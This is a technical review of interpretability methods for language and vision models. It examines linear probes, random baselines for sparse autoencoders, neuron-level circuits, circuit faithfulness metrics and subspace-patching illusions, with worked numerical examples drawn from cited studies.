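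Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how easily a probe can succeed by using correlated features. They studied concept directions, the directions of linear probes trained to detect concepts such as "horse". TCAV, which Adebayo and colleagues tested with planted cues, uses such directions. They used ResNet-50 and trained each concept probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. After training a horse probe, they collected 50 images without horses that it had mistaken for horse images. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses.

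The second probe was trained without images of horses, but it could detect them. Over 148 concepts, such probes averaged 74% accuracy on new images, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. A user who checked only the accuracy might well accept either probe. The directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", objects that appear in similar scenes, had a similarity of 0.44.

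Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that ordinary probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations. The accuracy of the second probe is strong evidence that other features are enough to detect a concept fairly well. The similarity is weaker evidence about what the first probe learned, because the first probe's mistakes served as training examples for the second, so some resemblance was built in. The small training sets probably increased the reliance on spurious correlations. There were far more activations than images, and a linear probe could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, so many different directions would have fitted equally well.

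A more recent approach finds and removes the internal features that a probe depends on, instead of removing the probe's direction. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which features of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, contributed to a probe's score for toxicity and which contributed to the model's next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word for every prompt and barely affected the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that the mechanism that encodes the concept is separate from the one that produces the output.

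This separation results partly from how they chose the features. The first group excluded every feature that their method had linked to the next word, so removing it should leave that word unchanged. Removing the features that the two groups shared lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the first group did, and it changed the next word for 38% of prompts. For a probe that detects whether statements are true, removing the shared features changed the next word for 67% of prompts. The model may have used the information about toxicity or truth to choose its next word, or the shared features may also have carried something else that the prediction depended on.

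## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of latents from a network's activations without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each latent stands for. Unlike with a probe, which looks for a property chosen and labelled in advance, they may discover concepts that nobody thought to look for. But with tens of thousands of latents to inspect, they are also likely to find some that look meaningful by chance. To measure this, researchers have randomised the network that an SAE describes and, separately, parts of the SAE itself.

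### The training objective and the four usual measures

The idea behind SAEs is that a network has more features than its activations have dimensions. It can fit them in by giving each feature its own direction and activating only a few at a time. A list of activations h is then a sum

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

in which the f's are feature directions and most of the a's are zero. The SAE should recover these directions as its dictionary entries. However, training rewards only accurate reconstruction and, through the penalty λ‖z‖₁, few and small coefficients. Nothing in it compares the latents with the network's own features.

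Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "bird" as (0, 1), so that a text about a red bird gives h = (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs h with two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a "red bird" latent of length 1 pointing along (1, 1) uses a single coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both SAEs reconstruct h perfectly, so if the training texts often mention red birds, the objective favours the "red bird" latent, even though the network represents colour and animal separately.

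Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest coefficients at each position in a text. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use the four most common. The first, explained variance, measures reconstruction:

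1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average of all the activations. The result is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average.

The second measure is the automatic labelling score. Korznikov and colleagues computed it for 200 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, in these steps:

1. Collect up to 15 texts on which the latent is most active.
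2. Ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for a short description of what they have in common, such as "sentiment terms".
3. Assemble 100 test texts, 50 that activate the latent to varying degrees and 50 random ones that do not.
4. Give the description to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, which predicts for each text whether the latent is active.
5. Take the share of correct predictions as the score.

If the second copy is right about 44 of the 50 activating texts and 46 of the 50 random ones, the score is 0.90. Guessing would give 0.50. Vague labels can score well on this test. If a latent responds only to the word "Monday", the label "expressions of time" will still get a high score as long as few of the random texts mention time.

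In sparse probing, researchers find the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment. They train a probe on that latent alone. High accuracy means a single latent tracks the concept.

Causal editing tests whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. Researchers encode the word "Paris", replace some of its latent values with those for "Tokyo", and put the decoded result back into the model. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit with no effect scores about 0.5.

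### Labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the saliency sanity checks to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version had every weight matrix replaced with noise of the same mean and variance. A second was the same but kept the trained word embeddings, and a third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

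In their slightly different labelling test, a language model saw texts with some words marked and judged from the label whether those words had activated the latent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The randomised versions scored relatively low for the smallest models, which fits an earlier study of one-layer transformers where labelling scores separated trained from random networks.

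The scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active latents. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than their standard SAE, but its labelling scores were similar.

The control suggests that the labels were describing latents for particular words. In the randomised networks, a word still has the same embedding each time it occurs, so it produces a consistent pattern in the activations, and an SAE can learn a latent for that pattern. For example, one latent from a fully randomised network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labelled it as nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something, which is much more abstract than the string "Stark".

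Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) activate a latent. Let pₜ be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its most active examples. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

The entropy of the distribution of tokens that activate a latent is 0 bits if the latent responds to a single token and 2 bits if it responds equally to four. The average entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in trained models, but in randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

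Entropy is more informative when combined with the labelling score. High entropy alone does not indicate an abstract concept, since the control had high entropy throughout and its latents made no sense. In the randomised networks, latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens generally had worse labels. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well, and these are the best candidates for concepts that the network learned.

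An SAE trained on a random network can nevertheless be faithful to it, because the network preserves real structure in the text. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries, then multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse coefficients z the same, so an SAE that recovers z from that layer has found real structure in the input. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which effect matters more. In either case, a high labelling score doesn't show that training produced the latent. Probes raised the same ambiguity, since they could predict sentiment and parts of speech from random layers.

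The result may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way most words are, so sparsity in the input is a poorer guide to meaning in chess than in text.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each example. They then trained four SAE designs with settings that matched the data: 3,200 latents each, with about 20 active at a time.

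When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.8). JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests dictionaries of several sizes, also recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as in real networks. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity here, so the three weaker designs captured more of a typical example than their low recovery rates suggest.

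TopK recovered the features in the first version, so the data contained enough information to identify them. The other designs failed because training led them to different dictionaries that also reconstructed the activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per example, which allows fewer such dictionaries.

There is no list of a real language model's true features to check SAEs against, so the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose training they restricted. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent activates, and its decoder determines which direction the latent contributes. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained only its thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version,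 they let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. If the usual measures detect learned features, fully trained SAEs should do much better on them than all three restricted versions.

The results below are for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at a time. They include a soft-frozen version with a tighter limit of 0.95.

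| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, limit 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, limit 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Random decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For labelling, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures for the baselines, such as 0.87 for labelling and 0.69 for sparse probing, come from more than one version. The 0.69 came from a random decoder whose directions they sampled to resemble real activations.

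"Match" overstates how well the handicapped versions did against trained SAEs. The tests compared trained SAEs with each handicapped version on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Some of the ties are also uninformative, because every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing on the later Gemma layer, which is about what an edit with no effect would score.

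The soft-frozen version is also only partly random, because its latents can move toward real features. Under the limit of 0.8, a latent that starts at a random direction r can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is a real feature at right angles to r. Its cosine similarity to f is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any latent, which rules out close alignment but not this kind of partial alignment.

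Even the limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of 0.31. This small freedom seems to matter, because in the table explained variance was 0.69 with it and 0.43 without it, and the score for causal editing was 0.68 with it and 0.56 without it.

Another reason the soft-frozen version scored high on labelling is that its encoder could learn freely, and the labelling test depends only on when a latent activates. The random encoder is therefore the stricter baseline for this measure, and only about 30% of its latents had labelling scores above 0.7. The experiment still shows that latents can get good labels when their decoder directions are mostly random, so a researcher who finds a well-labelled latent can't assume that the network uses its direction.

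Handicapped versions of TopK also stayed competitive on the real model. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified set-up, but this doesn't follow from their evidence. If the usual measures don't show whether an SAE has recovered the true features, similar scores don't show that TopK failed to recover them. TopK also recovered features best on a second synthetic data set, in which features were correlated. The choice of design may therefore matter a great deal in ways that the usual measures don't detect.

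### Noisy measures and unstable dictionaries

A comparison with a random baseline is informative only if the measure it uses is reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and used the spread to estimate how far apart two single scores must be to indicate a real difference. The threshold was 0.016 for automatic labelling and 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent. By these thresholds, the gap of 0.02 that Korznikov and colleagues found in labelling is just large enough to count as real, while their gap of 0.03 in sparse probing could be noise. The thresholds come from a different SAE, so this is only a rough guide.

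Chanin next tracked the scores during training. When researchers ablated 500 latents, two of the scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The first, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe that has learned a biased rule, for example because all the doctors in its training data were men. Researchers ablate the latents most closely associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. The second, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether ablating the latents for one profession damages the probe for that profession more than the probes for others.

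For the third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features and compared each metric's scores with how closely the latents matched those features. Sparse probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 when the SAE was large enough to include at least some of the relevant features. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 at its usual setting, but a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents ablated, the correlation was −0.64.

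This doesn't contradict the finding that random dictionaries do well on sparse probing. A score can rise with the quality of the SAE and still be high for a random dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will happen to track a given concept. Automatic labelling could not undergo the synthetic test because it needs real text. Chanin also trained four closely related SAE variants from three random seeds each. Seven of 34 scores could reliably separate the variants, and automatic labelling was not among them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

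Chanin cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. One possible reason is that latents stay near their random starting points, so different seeds produce different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had hardly moved from where they started.

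The latents an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find "canonical units of analysis". Larger dictionaries contain latents that smaller ones lack, and some latents can be broken down into combinations of others. For instance, a small dictionary might have one latent for birds, while a larger one has separate latents for red birds and seabirds. Both may describe the activations well, but there is no special reason to treat either as the network's own list of concepts.

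Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, show that changing a latent that tracks one concept may affect more than that concept. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two language models. Most latents were sensitive to only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents, and probes generally needed about ten of them to reach full accuracy. Changing the latent most correlated with a concept often changed the model's output in other respects too. A latent's correlation with a concept is therefore weak evidence of what changing the latent will do.

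### Reading neurons instead

These doubts, and evidence that simpler methods often beat SAEs on practical tasks, have revived interest in single neurons. Researchers had largely abandoned them because many seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. But neurons are part of the network, so studying them requires no trained dictionary and introduces no reconstruction error.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies compared SAE latents with the wrong values. A transformer layer contains a block that computes neuron activations, applying a non-linear function to each one separately, and then mixes them into an output. The earlier studies used this mixed output. When Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations instead, they found circuits about 100 times smaller.

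Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the strength of this preference. The researchers set everything outside a circuit C to its average activation and computed

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

where m(∅) is the preference that remains when they do this to the whole network. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the full preference. They also ablated the circuit and left the rest intact, which should bring the value close to 0 if the circuit is mechanism-complete. About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both tests, which made neurons as economical as SAE latents. This required a better way of choosing neurons than Integrated Gradients, with which SAE latents kept a small advantage.

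In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful automatic labels, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the labels. Selecting neurons for their meaningful labels makes the circuit look tidier than it is, but the interventions provide evidence beyond the labels.

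Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* describes a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. One example is an image-classifier neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but Cammarata argues that it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

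In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so more of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines this too loosely and worries that an account of a neuron's main function may leave out other things it does. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and IBTimes UK reports that a technical companion paper is still to come.

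This work uses no dictionary, so random dictionaries cannot test it, but other random baselines apply. The natural baseline for a circuit is a random set of neurons of the same size, which Arora and colleagues do not include in their main comparisons. To test claims about what neurons mean, auditors could label neurons from a trained network and a randomised copy without knowing which network each neuron came from. The press accounts of Cammarata's audit mention no such comparison. Trained neurons might well have one main job more often than random ones, since Heap and colleagues would not be surprised to find neurons in a random network responding to several concepts. But under a loose enough standard, many random neurons could also be judged to have one main job, and the figure of 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how many.

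## Interventions on circuits: do they capture the mechanism, and all of it?

A circuit is a claim about how multiple parts of a network work together, whereas a label for a neuron or latent describes a single part. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject.

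### Patching one pair of sentences

The quantity to explain is the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John). A logit is a word's raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on such sentences was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

Activation patching needs a second sentence that keeps the grammar but removes the clue, for example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name occurs twice here, so nothing singles out one recipient. To measure the contribution of one attention head, a researcher would:

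1. Run the model on the Gary sentence and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the Mary sentence, but overwrite the head's output with the stored one.
3. Subtract the new logit difference from the original one.

If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2, the head's effect is 1.5. The patch removes only the information that differs between the two sentences. Both sentences should end with a name, so the patched head can still pass on the information that a name comes next.

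Wang and colleagues used a finer version called path patching, which overwrites a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. They worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the attention of later heads, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

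### Three criteria for a circuit

To test the circuit C as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated all other heads in the model M. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. Let F(C) be the average logit difference that remains, F(M) that of the full model, and C∖K the circuit after a set of parts K has been taken out. They set three criteria:

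- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C there is a set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The second criterion, completeness, tests whether the circuit includes the whole mechanism. Suppose a model M contains two identical circuits, and either one is enough for a logit difference of 3. A researcher who finds only the first, C, gets F(C) = F(M) = 3, a perfect score for faithfulness. Removing the first circuit from both C and M shows that C is incomplete, because C then scores 0 while the model still scores 3. The minimality test also has to remove a set of components K, because when an explanation includes both circuits, removing part of one has no effect until the other is gone.

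The 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Each head also passed the minimality test, although some changed the result by little more than 1% of the full score.

The circuit fell short on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. But when they built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the full logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an interpretation for them.

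A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A simpler circuit, without the negative name movers and some of the other heads, scored within 0.1 of the full model, while the larger circuit's score differed by 0.46. Yet even tests with random subsets of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The larger circuit covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that contain the neurons, running in all these tests. When they ablated every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

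The explanation predicted a weakness. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When they instead added another mention of John, the name already repeated, it did so 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

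### How the ablation changes the score

The figure of 87% belongs to one way of measuring. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit and varied the method. Three choices mattered:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of an average, lowered it.
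- Ablating at every word position, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered it too.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test is lenient because it leaves every connection among the 26 heads in place, including those the circuit diagram omits. The test that best matches their description gave a median well over 100%. The connections missing from the diagram therefore seem, on balance, to work against the right answer.

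A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before computing a percentage, or compute a percentage for each sentence and then average. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.5, or 70%. Computing the percentages first gives 50% and 150%, which average 100%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by computing the percentages first. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

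Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and they don't single out one ablation as right. They illustrate this with Tracr models, tiny transformers compiled from a program instead of trained, so the correct circuit is known. One model computes the fraction of letters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection look unnecessary, but replacing them with zeros removes the position and the model fails. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

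Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods against the circuit required under zero ablation, although the methods themselves replaced activations with those from other inputs. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and for the reference circuit, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. In the indirect-object task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must also work out that a name should come next. This isn't necessary when activations are replaced with averages, which already carry that information.

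This is a fair defence of having several methods, but it weakens any claim, made without further details, that a circuit is "87% faithful". Deletion tests for attribution maps had a similar problem with the choice of fill colour.

### Known circuits against strict tests and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into pass-or-fail statistical tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit should outscore the full model on half of the inputs, give or take ten percentage points. In the independence test, the scores of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the original model's scores. In the minimality test, each connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection on a random path that the researchers add to it.

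They tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models. The four were the indirect-object circuit, the induction circuit, a circuit that completes Python documentation, and one that picks a plausible end year for a war.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
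| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| End year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, and the other two come from toy models. Passing either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes unless the data show a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

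The indirect-object circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, but Shi and colleagues later found that they could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect. These results are compatible because Wang and colleagues first removed other parts that might do the same job, whereas Shi and colleagues left them in place. A part with a duplicate can therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

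The known circuits did much better than random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model.

The size of the damage can be misleading, though. When Shi and colleagues removed components by replacing their activations with those from an altered sentence, removing the indirect-object circuit had a larger effect than removing the entire model, which amounts to running the model on the altered sentence. This did not happen with zero ablation.

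Comparing a circuit with a random set of components of equal size shows whether the circuit matters more than chance would predict, but not whether it matters for that task in particular. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore also compared each circuit with those for other tasks. They used five models and six tasks, including the indirect-object task, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all attention heads and MLP blocks and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components they kept for at least half of its examples.

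On most tasks, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. But ablating a different task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. In one model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A circuit can therefore beat the random baseline because the model needs its components for almost every task.

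Overlap between two circuits may not mean that the tasks share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in an indirect-object circuit also served a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between addition and science questions, where a shared algorithm is much less likely.

Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on it by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons, although few neurons recurred from one example to the next. On most tasks, ablating these circuits also lowered accuracy clearly more than ablating random sets of equal size, a comparison missing from the main results of Arora and colleagues. The exceptions were a Boolean logic task, where the difference was small,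 and the indirect-object task, where ablating the circuit left accuracy unchanged. A preliminary test on one model gave similar results for circuits of sparse autoencoder latents.

The scoring method influenced the circuits more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For heads and MLP blocks, circuits for the same task from two scoring methods had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks from a single method had an overlap of 0.56. The methods rank components automatically, and nobody worked out what each component in these circuits does, whereas Wang and colleagues did so for their heads. The result is evidence against treating such a ranking as an explanation, but weaker evidence against circuits that researchers have analysed part by part.

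### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to break when they ablated all at once the name movers (the heads that copy the answer). The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, so the small drop does not show that the name movers hardly matter. The researchers added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others did various things, such as copying both names equally.

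Ablating components one at a time will miss some that matter. Tests of the completeness criterion guard against this by removing sets of components together, but there are too many sets to try them all.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout during training, which trains a network to work with parts missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer partly compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the most likely next word. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that several families of models also compensate for the ablation of single heads, but imperfectly and noisily.

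The word "compensate" suggests that a component changes what it does when another one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it usually doesn't. They describe the response of a later unit as a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal from the ablated component, and own and γ are constants of the unit. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's score and a later unit always subtracts half of what the head adds, so that γ = −½. Together they contribute 2 − 1 = 1. Ablating the head removes both the 2 and the −1, so the score falls by 1 instead of 2. It looks as if the later unit had stepped in, but it followed the same rule all along.

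Ahmad and colleagues tested this by having four models from different families judge factual statements. Of the 81 later directions the researchers examined, 68 fitted the line. This is good evidence that fixed counterweights are common, but it doesn't settle the case of the backup name movers, because the task was different and 13 directions did not fit. Under either account, the drop in score after ablating a head understates what the head contributed.

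### Patching a direction inside a component

One component can carry several features, so researchers also patch single directions within it. Let a and b be a component's activations on two inputs, and v a direction of length 1. Patching from a into b along v replaces b with

b + (a · v − b · v) v

and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can produce the expected output by a route that the model does not normally use.

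Take two units. The first holds the input, but no later part of the network reads it. The second is always 0, but if it weren't, the network would add twice its value to the output. Input 1 gives the activations (1, 0) and input 5 gives (5, 0). A researcher now patches from input 5 into input 1:

- Along the first unit, the result is (5, 0), and the output stays the same because nothing reads that unit.
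- Along the second unit, nothing changes, because it is 0 for both inputs.
- Along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, the patch adds (2, 2) and the result is (3, 2). The second unit now adds 4 to the output.

The diagonal combines a unit that varies but has no effect on the output with a unit that can affect the output but never varies. A third unit in the full example copies the input to the output, so the network normally returns 1 for input 1. After the diagonal patch, it returns 1 + 4 = 5, the same as it returns for input 5. A researcher who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the input, when the third unit does.

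Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. They searched in an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Patching the trained direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. The weights map at least three quarters of the block's dimensions to zero, so many such directions could exist.

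For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference. After the same correction, the reduction was 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped invent the alignment search, reproduced the main results but dispute what they mean in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They note that the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They also warn that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can reflect a tiny change in the output. For example, the logit difference halves if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 started these experiments with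 odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Cutting the logit difference by 46.7% lowers those odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large change even if it seldom alters the answer.

Their second objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the example above, they took the third unit's direction, removed the part that the output weights map to zero, and patched along what remained. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the one unit that carries the input looked illusory.

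This figure depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the direction to length 1 after removing part of it, although the patching formula requires that length. They expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it changes the activations to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third unit passes the test. The diagonal then gives 5 as well. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the two directions in this network, which supports the objection in a different way.

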